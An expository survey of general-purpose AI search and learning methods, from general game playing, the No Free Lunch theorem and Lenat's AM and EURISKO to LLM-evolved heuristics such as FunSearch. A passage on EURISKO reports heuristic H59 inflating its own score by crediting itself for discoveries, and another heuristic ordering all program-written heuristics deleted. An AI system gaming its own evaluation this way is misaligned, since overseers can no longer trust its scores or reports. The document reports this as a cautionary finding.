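From 2007, Monte Carlo tree search was more successful, because random play-outs need only the rules and a final result. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, used it to win in 2007 and 2008. The program also averaged each move's results across all its play-outs, whatever the position, and tried moves with good averages more often. For example, if taking the centre square tended to lead to wins, it tried that move early in positions it had never seen.

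The competition matches general players against one another, so it does not directly measure how far they trail specialists. In chess the gap is very large. A general player has minutes to prepare, usually examines positions far more slowly because it must interpret logical rules, and learns little from random play-outs. AlphaZero narrows the gap by learning, but only after millions of practice games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (Goldwaser and Thielscher, 2020) adapted AlphaZero's method to games in the competition's language and got competitive results, but the program needed separate training for each game. The general player's advantage is that it can play a newly invented game, which Stockfish cannot.

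### The No Free Lunch theorem

Weak methods, FF and general game players all do better on some problems than on others. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that any search method must have this unevenness. In their setting, a problem is a function f that gives a value to each of a finite set of points. A search method a decides which point to check next from the values it has seen, and never checks a point twice. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

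Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every possible function f

Here m is the number of checks, d is a particular list of m values, and P is the probability that the method obtains d on problem f. The two sums are equal for every list, so any measure of success that depends only on the values obtained has the same average for both methods.

We can check this by hand with three points that are each true or false, because only eight functions are possible. Suppose the aim is to find a true value (1). Method A checks the points in order. Method B checks point 2 first. If it is true, B checks point 1 and then point 3. If it is false, B checks point 3 and then point 1.

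| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | What A sees | Checks A needs | What B sees | Checks B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | – | 0 0 0 | – |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 3 | 0 1 0 | 2 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 2 | 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 2 | 1 0 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 | 3 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 1 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **11** | | **11** |

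Each method produces each of the eight possible lists exactly once, but on different functions. To check the formula with m = 2, take the list "false, then true". Method A produces it on two functions (0 1 0 and 0 1 1), and so does method B (0 0 1 and 1 0 1), so both sums are 2. B's choice of a second point depends on the first value it finds, but this doesn't help, because exactly half of the functions that match the values found so far are true at any unchecked point.

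Wolpert had published a similar result for learning in 1996. If a learner knows that a function is true at points 1 and 2, the function's values at points 1 to 3 must be 1 1 0 or 1 1 1. Averaged over both possibilities, either guess for point 3 is right half the time. Without a prior assumption about which functions are likely, data about some points gives no information about the others.

### Why real problems are different

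The theorem gives every possible function equal weight, and methods that perform equally under that weighting can perform differently when some functions are more likely than others. Suppose values never fall from left to right, which leaves 0 0 0, 0 0 1, 0 1 1 and 1 1 1. A method that starts from the right finds a true value at its first check whenever there is one. Over the three functions that contain a true value, it needs 3 checks in total, while method A needs 6. On the four functions that were ruled out, it needs 8 checks and method A needs 5. Both methods still need 11 checks over all seven functions, but if those four never occur, the method that starts from the right keeps its advantage without the extra checks.

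Real problems seem to come from a small and unusual part of the space of all functions. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that assign true or false to each of 1,024 points, and storing one as a plain table takes 1,024 bits. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ computer programs are shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one in 16 million of these functions can be written as such a program. Nearly all functions are essentially random tables with no pattern to exploit. The problems people want to solve usually have much shorter descriptions than a full table. For example, the rules of chess fit on a few pages, but a list of all legal positions and their correct results would be far too long to write down.

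Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real-world data tends to have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that neural networks are biased towards low complexity too. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. In their experiments, networks designed for images could also compress datasets from unrelated fields, and language models were more likely to generate simple sequences even when their weights were random. This bias towards simplicity is an inductive bias, meaning an assumption that favours some solutions before the evidence comes in, but it suits a very wide range of tasks.

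Their reply rebuts the use of the No Free Lunch theorem against broad methods, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular broad method will work well, because a short description can be very hard to find. For example, the output of a good cipher comes from a short program and a short key, yet it looks random to anyone without the key. A learner with limited computing time therefore needs problems whose patterns are both simple and possible to detect. The theorem can't be used to determine whether a given problem has such patterns.

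### The inductive-bias argument

A related argument claims that broad learners are impossible in practice. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, sets it out as one of several arguments in a wider debate over the "bootstrap fallacy". It runs as follows:

1. Every learning system needs an inductive bias.
2. The faster and more effective the learning, the stronger the bias must be.
3. The stronger the bias, the narrower the range of things the system can learn, and the more likely it is to get stuck at a local maximum.
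4. Any usable learning system is therefore of limited generality, and a universal one cannot exist.

Hall compares this with the older dilemma that strong methods are brittle and weak methods fail on all but small problems. He uses "universal" to mean able to improve itself without limit, a much stronger property than being able to learn many things.

The No Free Lunch results support the first premise. The third premise is weaker, because a bias can either exclude possibilities or merely rank them. In the example of the eight functions, suppose a learner starts with a strong bias towards constant functions, giving 0 0 0 and 1 1 1 a probability of 35 per cent each and the other six 5 per cent each. If points 1 and 2 are true, the learner gives "true" at point 3 a probability of 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05), or 87.5 per cent, while a learner with no bias would give it 50 per cent. If point 1 is true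 and point 2 is false, the constant functions are ruled out, and the learner rates the two remaining functions as equally likely. A learner that had excluded everything except constant functions would then have no answer for point 3.

The ranking bias can still mislead the learner. If the true function is 1 1 0, the learner is 87.5 per cent confident of the wrong value at point 3. More data can correct this mistake, so the learner can still learn all eight functions, and it learns the likely ones faster.

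Hall's own counterexample, Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, is the extreme case. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2^−L, so a program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. This very strongly favours simplicity but rules out no computable pattern. Solomonoff proved that, for true/false sequences, the total expected squared error of the predictions is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program describing the source. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total stays below about 350 however long the sequence continues, so the average error per prediction falls towards zero.

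No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. Hall grants that the result is therefore only suggestive, but he takes it to show that there is no fixed level beyond which approximations cannot improve. That is enough to show that "no broad learner can exist" does not follow from "some bias is needed". It does not show that a broad learner can be fast, and the second premise, which is about speed, still holds in a modified form. A system that keeps more possibilities open generally needs more data or computation to choose among them, as Soar did when it had no task-specific rules to guide its search.

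The conclusion also depends on what "limited generality" means. Any learner that finishes in a reasonable time will fail on almost all of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions in the earlier example, but this matters little in practice because hardly anyone needs to learn a random table. Showing a limit that matters would require identifying useful, learnable problems that every broad learner must fail on, and Hall's account of the argument includes no such problems.

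Hall also replies that a bias need not stay fixed. In his view, the human mind has many special-purpose modules, each with its own bias, and a general learning ability whose bias comes from experience. Individuals often end up with the wrong bias, but a scientific community can try many and eventually find one that fits. A limit on one learner is therefore a poor guide to the limit on a group of different learners. However, Hall also concludes that the scientific community is an actual example of universality. His evidence is that science has not yet reached a limit anyone can identify, which does not rule out a limit further on.

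Searching over biases also requires further assumptions that may be wrong, because a community has to decide which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. Hall cites Alfred Wegener as a maverick who overcame an orthodoxy. Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, but most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s, after new measurements of the sea floor.

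## Programs that invent their own heuristics

Hall answered the inductive-bias argument by arguing that a bias can change with experience. Decades earlier, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had tried to build such change into a program. His first attempt, AM, explored mathematics using heuristics he had written. Its successor, EURISKO, used heuristics to write and revise other heuristics. EURISKO won two national war-game tournaments, and Lenat described how much he had helped it and why the method worked poorly elsewhere.

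### AM

AM, which Lenat finished in 1976, looked for interesting concepts and conjectures. As he explains in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), it started with 243 heuristics and about 100 concepts from set theory, such as sets, lists and union. Each concept had about 20 slots for information such as examples, generalisations and conjectures. Most slots were empty, so the program began with roughly 2,000 small tasks, each to fill in one slot.

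AM kept these tasks on an agenda, ranked by the reasons for doing them. For the top task, it gathered and ran the heuristics attached to the task's concept and to every more general concept. These heuristics could fill the slot, define a new concept or add more tasks. One heuristic led AM to study f(x, x) for any function f that takes two inputs of the same kind. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring.

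AM used another heuristic to look for inputs that produce an unusually large or small result. It applied this to the function that lists a number's divisors, and so defined groups of numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors. Those with two are the primes. AM sorted the numbers from 1 to 1,000 into these groups and found that every number with three divisors, such as 4, 9, 25 and 49, was the square of a prime.

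AM started with no concept of number. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes how it reached one by modifying a test of whether two sets are equal. The original test takes an element from the first set, checks that the second set contains it, removes it from both, and repeats until both are empty. Randomly chosen sets rarely pass, and one of AM's heuristics was to loosen any test that rarely succeeds. AM dropped the check, so the new test removed one element from each set at a time. Two sets passed if they ran out together, meaning they had the same number of elements.

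In its longest run, which took a couple of hours, AM defined several hundred concepts, about half of them reasonable. It reached arithmetic and conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. AM proved neither conjecture, because it only looked for patterns in examples.

Then the proportion of useless ideas rose sharply. AM defined numbers that are both odd and even. It also found that 3, 5 and 7 are the only three consecutive primes spaced two apart, but it missed the simple reason, which is that any three whole numbers spaced two apart include a multiple of 3. Its heuristics were about sets, and it was now working on concepts far removed from them. To find any specific heuristics for pairs of primes such as 11 and 13, it had to trace the definition back through primes, divisors,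 multiplication and addition to the union of sets. When Lenat added a few dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM soon bogged down there too.

### Why a fixed set of heuristics wears out

Lenat concluded that a fixed set of heuristics becomes less useful as a field develops. He based a research plan on five claims: heuristics can develop a new field of knowledge; the field needs new heuristics as it grows; existing heuristics can produce them; the field also needs new representations, or ways of writing its knowledge down; and heuristics can produce those too. He saw no need for a separate level of rules about heuristics, because a heuristic for improving concepts could also improve heuristics.

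He called heuristics "compiled hindsight". In his account, they work because the world is roughly continuous, so an action that suited one situation will probably suit a similar one. That reason weakens as the situations become less alike. For example, drawing a diagram is a good way to test a conjecture in plane geometry, but it often misleads in real analysis, which studies functions in general. A drawn curve will almost certainly be smooth, so it will suggest properties that other functions lack.

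Lenat pictured a heuristic's usefulness as a curve plotted against the task. The curve is positive over some range of tasks, may drop below zero just outside it, and returns to zero for tasks so different that the heuristic is never used. Making the heuristic's action more specific gives a taller, narrower curve, though the area under it seemed to him to stay about the same. This is again the trade-off between power and generality, but as a metaphor. Lenat granted that there was no procedure for plotting the curves and no agreement on what the axes should measure.

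Specialising old heuristics is an obvious way to get new ones, but it can add nothing useful. "Hit a faulty overhead projector", for example, is no more useful than "hit a faulty device". Lenat, Herbert Simon and the mathematician Woody Bledsoe went through AM's 243 heuristics and found an equivalent set of fewer than fifty, so most of the specialised rules had added little. Lenat called this a severe blow to anyone hoping to generate heuristics by specialisation. He saw two ways round it. A specialised rule might be better in some other respect, such as speed, and a program could also create rules by analogy.

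### How EURISKO revised its rules

In *EURISKO*, Lenat describes a program with three nested loops. The outer loop chooses a topic, such as number theory or games, and works on it for minutes to days. The middle loop chooses a task within the topic, such as finding examples of prime numbers that read the same backwards. The inner loop chooses a heuristic that might help with the task and applies it. After each step, EURISKO records the result and how long the step took.

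Lenat stored heuristics in the same format as mathematical concepts, as records with named slots, so a heuristic could operate on other heuristics or even on itself. Each record included a "worth" from 0 to 1,000 that rose or fell with results. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons describe a rule to look for specialised versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes just took up a lot of time. The rule fitted its own description, so EURISKO applied it to itself and produced, among others, a useful rule to look for extreme specialisations of anything that usually wasted time.

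The history of a heuristic called H12 shows how an edit could go wrong and still leave something useful behind:

1. H12 had worked many times, and another heuristic proposed generalising anything with a good record. EURISKO put this on an agenda as a task.
2. H12 had a quick preliminary test for whether it might be relevant, made up of conditions joined by AND. EURISKO changed AND to OR, so that meeting any one condition was enough.
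3. The new version passed the preliminary test much more often. But it was truly relevant no more often than before, and the test was no faster.
4. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND by OR in a heuristic's conditions, another never to generalise the preliminary test, and another never to change the main connective in any slot.
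5. Most of these rules were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and kept a record of how it did. The first survived, along with a variant of the second.

This is compounding on a very small scale, because a failed improvement produced a rule that made later attempts less wasteful. It is hard to tell from single cases how much such rules sped up the program overall. The clearest comparison comes from another of Lenat's experiments, a simulation of biological evolution. The animals hardly improved with random mutations, but improved quickly once EURISKO used rules it had learned about which changes went well together, such as thicker fur with smaller ears.

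### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known results came in *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. More than a hundred pages of rules set out the costs and effects of armour, engines, fuel and weapons. The battles need little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually wins. A ship has about 50 design parameters with about 10 possible values each, so there are about 10⁵⁰ possible ships, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships.

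Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO changed a design, simulated a battle and listed the differences between the winner and the loser. It then wrote several rules, each of which would have favoured the winner, and checked them against past battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The surviving rules limited the next round of changes.

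EURISKO based one of these rules on the wrong cause. Energy guns kept losing because ships could carry enough armour to stop them, but EURISKO generalised from the guns' inability to hit anything at long range. The resulting rule was that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth having in quantity, which Lenat still thought was good advice.

By 1982 EURISKO had used 1,300 hours of computer time on the game. A simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so the program could have run at most 39,000 battles. AlphaZero needed millions of practice games, and EURISKO needed far fewer partly because Lenat helped. About every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and EURISKO 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone.

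For the 1981 tournament, EURISKO produced a fleet of 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with dozens of small weapons each. Nearly all the other players brought about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun, much as the game's designers had found to be best with their own computer model. An enormous gun could sink a ship with every shot, but only one ship. A typical battle went like this:

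| Exchanges of fire | EURISKO's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

One more exchange of fire defeated the opponent. The fleet won all six rounds, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. Several opponents resigned after one or two exchanges.

One unusual ship decided the final. In a simulation, a fleet had lost everything but a lifeboat so small and agile that nothing could hit it. According to Lenat and his co-authors on the microcircuit work, EURISKO undervalued the lifeboat, and Lenat made sure that the tournament fleet included one. The rules allowed players to withdraw damaged ships for repair. Lenat pointed out to the other finalist that he could leave the lifeboat in the front line, repair the other ships and restart the battle as often as necessary, and the finalist surrendered without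 firing a shot.

The organisers then changed the rules. Among other things, they banned repairs, which made many of EURISKO's best designs illegal or useless. But the general heuristic of choosing a value close to the extreme, but not quite at it, still applied. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100 and an agility of 2, just above the minimum. For 1982, the same heuristic quickly led EURISKO to a ship with almost no defences. Most of that year's fleet was very fast and had no armour, which made it look almost like the reverse of the 1981 fleet, and it also won.

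So a design heuristic transferred to the new rules, although the designs themselves did not. But the transfer was only between two versions of one game, and Lenat was there to help both times. He also stressed that EURISKO had found loopholes in the rule book that had little application to real navies. For example, a hit cut a ship's crew to the next power of ten below, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. According to *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, the revised rules opened more loopholes than they closed. One made it worthwhile for a damaged ship to sink itself, so that it would not make the fleet less agile.

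Lenat thought EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped it. Human players designed fleets that resembled real ones, while EURISKO had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. This approach works best when the written rules fully define the problem. If the rules are only a model of something else, the search will tend to find the model's errors.

### Mathematics and microchips

EURISKO did less well in mathematics. It started with about 200 concepts, ran for about 500 hours and considered another thousand concepts, 200 of which proved interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics. One was to look for a fast way to compute the inverse of a function if the program will use the inverse even once. EURISKO got this from multiplication, which is quicker to compute than its inverse, finding all the factorisations of a number.

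That advice is useful in many fields, but it is not specific to numbers. Lenat reported with regret that EURISKO found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked. He suggested that mathematicians might have explored the area too thoroughly to leave anything for a shallow search to find. He may also have organised EURISKO's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

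EURISKO did better at designing three-dimensional microchips, then a very new field. It combined small regions of metal and semiconductor and worked out what the resulting device would do. One design computed two logical functions at once, and Lenat's co-author James Gibbons, an electronics researcher, built it in his laboratory in April 1982. People had contributed a good deal by twice changing the level at which the program described devices, first because the descriptions were too detailed and then because they were too abstract to produce designs that anyone could build. Even so, only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

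Lenat used cases like these to draw up a list of conditions for automated discovery. The field should be little explored and too large to search by hand, with many heuristics to find, and the program must be able to run its own experiments. He admitted that using these conditions to explain his results was circular, because he had derived them from those results. The circularity does not affect his point that a program experimenting only in a simulator cannot get beyond what the simulator contains. Such a program might rediscover Newton's laws from a simulation of Newton's physics, but it could never arrive at Einstein's.

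### Short expressions

Lenat attributed these mixed results mainly to the programming language, Lisp. AM defined each concept by a short piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of it. For instance, the test for a set of sets checked that something was a set and that each of its elements was too. AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout and get a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM was searching through short Lisp programs, and many of these correspond to useful mathematics because Lisp grew out of mathematical logic. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

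Length matters because the number of possible expressions grows exponentially with it. If a language has 10 symbols, there are 1,000 expressions three symbols long and 10 billion ten symbols long. Random changes will often produce a useful short expression if useful ones are common at that length, but they will hardly ever produce a useful long one. AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page as it built new concepts from old, and its success rate fell.

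Heuristics were much worse from the start. In the early versions, a heuristic had only two working parts, an IF and a THEN, and either could be more than a page of code. Lenat estimated that a typical heuristic in AM had about 20 blanks with about 100 ways to fill each one, which gives 10⁴⁰ well-formed heuristics for elementary mathematics alone, almost all of them useless. When he first had AM's heuristics edit one another, the results were terrible time after time.

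Lenat's remedy, which took about six years, was to split IF and THEN into dozens of specialised slots. Many heuristics ended by printing a message, for example, so he created a slot for final messages and removed the printing commands from the rest of the code. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small edits again produced many good heuristics. Because each slot had a known purpose and format, the program could also identify safe changes more reliably.

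EURISKO quickly rediscovered several standard electronic components because they were "short sentences" in the language that Lenat's team had defined for it. Part of what looks like discovery may therefore come from the choice of language. Lenat accepted this in AM's case. He gave little weight to its discovery of arithmetic because he had supplied it with bags, collections that can contain the same thing more than once, which suit arithmetic very well.

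A program that keeps discovering things therefore has to keep revising its language, or its new ideas will become too long to edit. EURISKO did some of this. When the slot for a microchip's parts began to fill with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries, the program split it into separate slots for gates, channels, wires and so on. On average it created one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics. But Lenat himself did most of the redesign that made EURISKO work, and he came to think that a suitable representation was even more necessary than new heuristics.

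### When the program could edit anything

EURISKO could change its own code as well as its heuristics. Lisp has a quick test called EQ, for whether two things are the same object in memory, and a slower one called EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. EURISKO found that anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL, and it went through parts of its own code swapping one test for the other. Most of the swaps were useless or introduced errors, but a few were improvements. Lenat compared large programs to living things because nearly every random change to their thousands of interdependent parts does harm.

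Lenat had also stored EURISKO's three main loops as ordinary concepts so that the program could improve them. This helped EURISKO explain what it was doing and detect infinite loops, but its attempts to improve the loops "always resulted in bugs". Lenat blamed the program's poor knowledge of programming and learning. EURISKO could therefore improve the rules that guided its search, but not the procedure that selected and ran them.

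A different kind of failure affected the scores EURISKO gave its heuristics. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat at first could not see why, but then found that whenever the program recorded a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

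Another heuristic, written by EURISKO itself, directed the program to delete every heuristic it had written. By luck, this heuristic was among the first that EURISKO deleted, which ended the problem.

Samuel faced a milder version of H59's problem in checkers and dealt with it by fixing the piece-count term by hand. The fleet contests measured success through simulated battles, which a design rule could win only by producing a better fleet under the game's rules. H59 could raise its score without producing anything because it could edit the record of which rules deserved credit, and an acceptance test becomes less reliable the more the program being tested can alter the test itself.

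### The critics and the broken cycle

In 1984 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a critique of AM, followed by a reply. In the critique, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that much AI research consisted of large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content was unclear, which left later researchers with nothing firm to build on. They used AM as their example because its techniques remained obscure despite its performance.

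Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* with an account of what had limited the programs. They attributed AM's decline to its inability to discover powerful heuristics for the new fields it reached, and said that learning such heuristics had proved much harder than they first thought. They also asked "where the meaning really resides" in a concept that a program discovers, and answered that representation plays a crucial part. Their account partly supplies the missing theory. It also strengthens the critics' case in one respect, because a reader of the original results could not have known how much those results depended on the match between Lisp and mathematics.

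Even AM's best-known discovery, the prime numbers, has more than one explanation. Lenat credits it to the heuristic about extreme cases. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) credits it to a heuristic that defines a new concept wherever two existing concepts partly overlap, in this case factorisations and pairs.

Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, had rebuilt parts of both programs. He concluded that a discovery program must form a closed cycle, in which it can use the concepts it produces to make more. A program that combines 100 concepts two at a time has 10,000 combinations to try, and then it stops. If it can also combine the results, the next round has about 100 million. That is too many to try, so the program needs heuristics to select among them, but the heuristics depend on the cycle to keep supplying new combinations.

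Haase found a place where AM broke the cycle. Once AM could tell whether two lists were the same size, a heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a standard form that would make all lists of the same size identical. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so any list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers", and AM then defined addition and multiplication for them.

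This step took AM from sets to arithmetic, and CANONIZE never worked again. It could only recognise groupings that came from a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or replacing elements, and a string of identical Ts has no structure to regroup. Haase also pointed out that AM had only produced a special kind of list. Lenat added the idea that each string stood for all collections of that size when he named this kind of list.

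In his own program, Cyrano, Haase replaced the strings with full categories, such as all lists with five elements, which the program could group again. He expected this to lead to fractions and to arithmetic on remainders, but Cyrano had not reached either when he described it. His diagnosis convincingly explains why CANONIZE stopped, but he had not yet shown that repairing the step would keep discovery going.

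Researchers also disagreed over how well Lenat had followed up his own work. In a Usenet post, Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had run follow-up studies into what caused its successes and failures. Haase considered Lenat's follow-up unusually thorough for AI, where most researchers dropped a program after a few examples. Lenat returned to the problem for years, but he studied it by building a new program and interpreting its behaviour. Removing one heuristic or one kind of slot at a time and measuring the loss, as Stockfish's developers later did with their search rules, would have given stronger evidence of what mattered.

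### When rules cost more than they save

A correct learned heuristic can take more time than it saves, like an accurate but slow evaluation term in Stockfish. The program has to check whether the rule applies, and the check takes time even when the rule does not apply. EURISKO's altered version of H12 had this fault, since it passed its preliminary test more often but was no more useful.

Researchers studied this cost closely in PRODIGY, a planning system that learned by explaining its own successes and failures. Suppose a planner tries to pick up a block that has another block on top of it. It can work out why the attempt failed and write a rule to reject any such attempt in future. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, state the condition for such a rule to be worth having, which is that its total benefit must exceed the total cost of testing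 whether it applies. The difficulty of meeting this condition became known as the utility problem. For a single rule, we can write it as

utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking

Here are three invented rules, with times in milliseconds per decision.

| Rule | Saving when it applies | How often it applies | Cost of checking | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
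| Broad | 20 | 40% | 3 | +5 |
| Specialised | 200 | 5% | 4 | +6 |
| Rarely relevant | 200 | 1% | 4 | −2 |

The last rule saves as much time as the specialised one whenever it applies, but it applies so rarely that checking for it takes more time than it saves. One such rule hardly matters, but a program that collected 300 of them would lose 0.6 seconds on every decision and could end up slower than it was before it learned anything.

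Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, pointed out that most earlier systems of this kind did not weigh the time a learned rule took to use against the time it saved. PRODIGY estimated both from how long each rule took to check, how often it applied and how much search it saved on training problems. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, praised Minton's study of PRODIGY as an excellent example of empirical research, which critics had found lacking in AM.

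AM and EURISKO reduced the work of checking heuristics in another way, by considering only those attached to the current concept and its generalisations. Measuring utility has the advantage of also finding rules that are no longer worth keeping. But the measurement holds only for problems like the ones used to make it. The specialised rule in the table saves more work than it adds as long as it applies to more than 2 per cent of decisions. If the program moves to a field where the rule applies to only 1 per cent, it slows the program down, and the program will not detect this unless it measures again.

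## Language models that write heuristics

Lenat had to redesign the language his programs were written in before small edits to a heuristic would often make sense. Large language models have learned from vast amounts of human code, so they can make sensible edits to ordinary programs without this redesign. Since 2023, researchers have used them to write heuristics, some of which outperform the best hand-engineered ones. A few model-written heuristics work well on kinds of problem that were not used to create them, but many fail as soon as the data change.

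### The FunSearch loop

FunSearch, a DeepMind system, set the pattern. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how it pairs a language model with an evaluator, a program that scores whatever the model writes. The cycle has four steps:

1. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of a function from an archive, favouring high scores and short code.
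2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1, and the language model writes version 2.
3. The evaluator runs the new version on a set of test inputs and combines the scores, for example by averaging them. It throws out any version that crashes, runs too long or gives invalid answers.
4. The surviving version goes into the archive, and the cycle starts again.

The archive is split into separate populations, called islands, so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other approach. From time to time, FunSearch clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of a strong program from another island. The language model never changes during a run, so all the progress is in the archive. The researchers chose a fast model over a better one and drew about a million samples from it.

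Most of the edits in such a loop are modest. *ReVEL* (Van, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 180 revisions that a model made in a later system of this kind. Of these, 89 rewrote the decision rules within the same family of algorithm, 75 changed only numbers, and 16 switched to a different family.

FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line, chosen from a grid with three possible values in each dimension. FunSearch evolved a function that ranks the grid's points, and a fixed procedure adds them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. The function did not have to work on anything else, because a single large cap set is a mathematical result in its own right.

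The second application, online bin packing, does require generalisation. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity before seeing the next, using as few bins as possible. Two simple hand-written rules are hard to beat. First Fit uses the first bin with enough room for the item, and Best Fit uses the fullest bin that still has enough room.

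*POETS* (2026) repeats FunSearch's bin-packing experiment and reports that First Fit exceeded the theoretical minimum number of bins by 4.23 per cent on problems with 5,000 items, while FunSearch's heuristic exceeded it by 0.68 per cent. On problems with 10,000 items, a size FunSearch had not trained on, First Fit exceeded the minimum by 4.20 per cent and FunSearch's heuristic by 0.32 per cent. A newer system matched FunSearch with a tenth of the evaluations.

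People still define the problem by writing the evaluator, choosing the test inputs and providing a first version of the function, which can be trivial. Romera-Paredes and colleagues got much better results when they also wrote a skeleton, the fixed code around the part that makes the decisions. In bin packing, the skeleton presents the items one by one and puts each into the bin with the highest score. The model writes only the scoring function, which receives the size of the current item and the space left in each bin.

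### Planning heuristics for unseen domains

Gestrin and Seipp used a similar loop to evolve domain-independent planning heuristics, a category that includes FF. Their acceptance test was much broader than FunSearch's, with ten problems from each of ten domains. They chose problems that FF took anywhere from under a second to about two and a half minutes to solve.

For each edit, the system picked one of three language models at random and asked it to rewrite a heuristic in C++. If the code failed to compile or run, a model received the error message and tried to repair it, up to four times. About 79 per cent of the programs worked at the first attempt, and 2.5 per cent never worked.

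A heuristic that solved a problem in t seconds, with a time limit of T, scored

problem score = 0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − log t / log T)

The score was 1 for a solution within a second and 0 for no solution. With a limit of 30 seconds, solving a problem in 20 seconds earns about 0.34 and solving it in 5 earns about 0.65. Counting only solved problems would give no credit for that improvement. Including the time gives the search gradual feedback between one newly solved problem and the next, which Minsky had found missing in hard problems.

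The archive sorted heuristics into 16 cells, using four bands for how well they guided the search and four for how fast they ran, and kept only the best heuristic in each cell. A slow, accurate heuristic and a quick, crude one could therefore both stay in the archive, and later versions could draw on ideas from either.

Each run lasted 320 iterations. Model fees averaged about $16 per run with no extra reasoning, $24 with a little and $33 with a medium amount. Half of the 18 runs started from FF and half from the "blind" heuristic, which gives every state except the goal the same value and so offers no guidance.

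The final test used 720 tasks from eight domains that were not in the training set. Gestrin and Seipp compared the evolved heuristics with 19 existing ones, using the same simple search for all.

| Heuristic | Origin | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best evolved heuristic | Evolved from blind | 368 |
| Additive heuristic | Hand-built | 352 |
| Faster version of FF | Evolved from FF | 352 |
| FF | Hand-built | 350 |
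| Number of unmet goals | Hand-built | 334 |
| Heuristic with the highest training score | Evolved from blind, in an earlier run | 306 |
| Blind | Hand-built | 116 |

The additive heuristic, the strongest of the hand-built ones, estimates the cost of reaching each goal separately and adds up the results. The best evolved heuristic solved 16 more tasks, or about 4.5 per cent more. The last few tasks tend to be much harder than average, so the lead is more impressive than its size suggests. But Gestrin and Seipp chose which evolved heuristics to highlight based on their test results, so part of the lead may be luck. The best planners also combine several heuristics, whereas this experiment tested them one at a time. The experiment still shows that an evolved heuristic can at least match decades of hand engineering in domains it was never trained on.

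### Starting from nothing

Runs that started from the blind heuristic reached training scores between 0.528 and 0.606, and runs that started from FF reached 0.543 to 0.586. Three of the nine runs from the blind heuristic beat every run from FF. A strong starting point seems to have narrowed the search. The best heuristic from the FF runs gives exactly the same estimates as FF but computes them faster.

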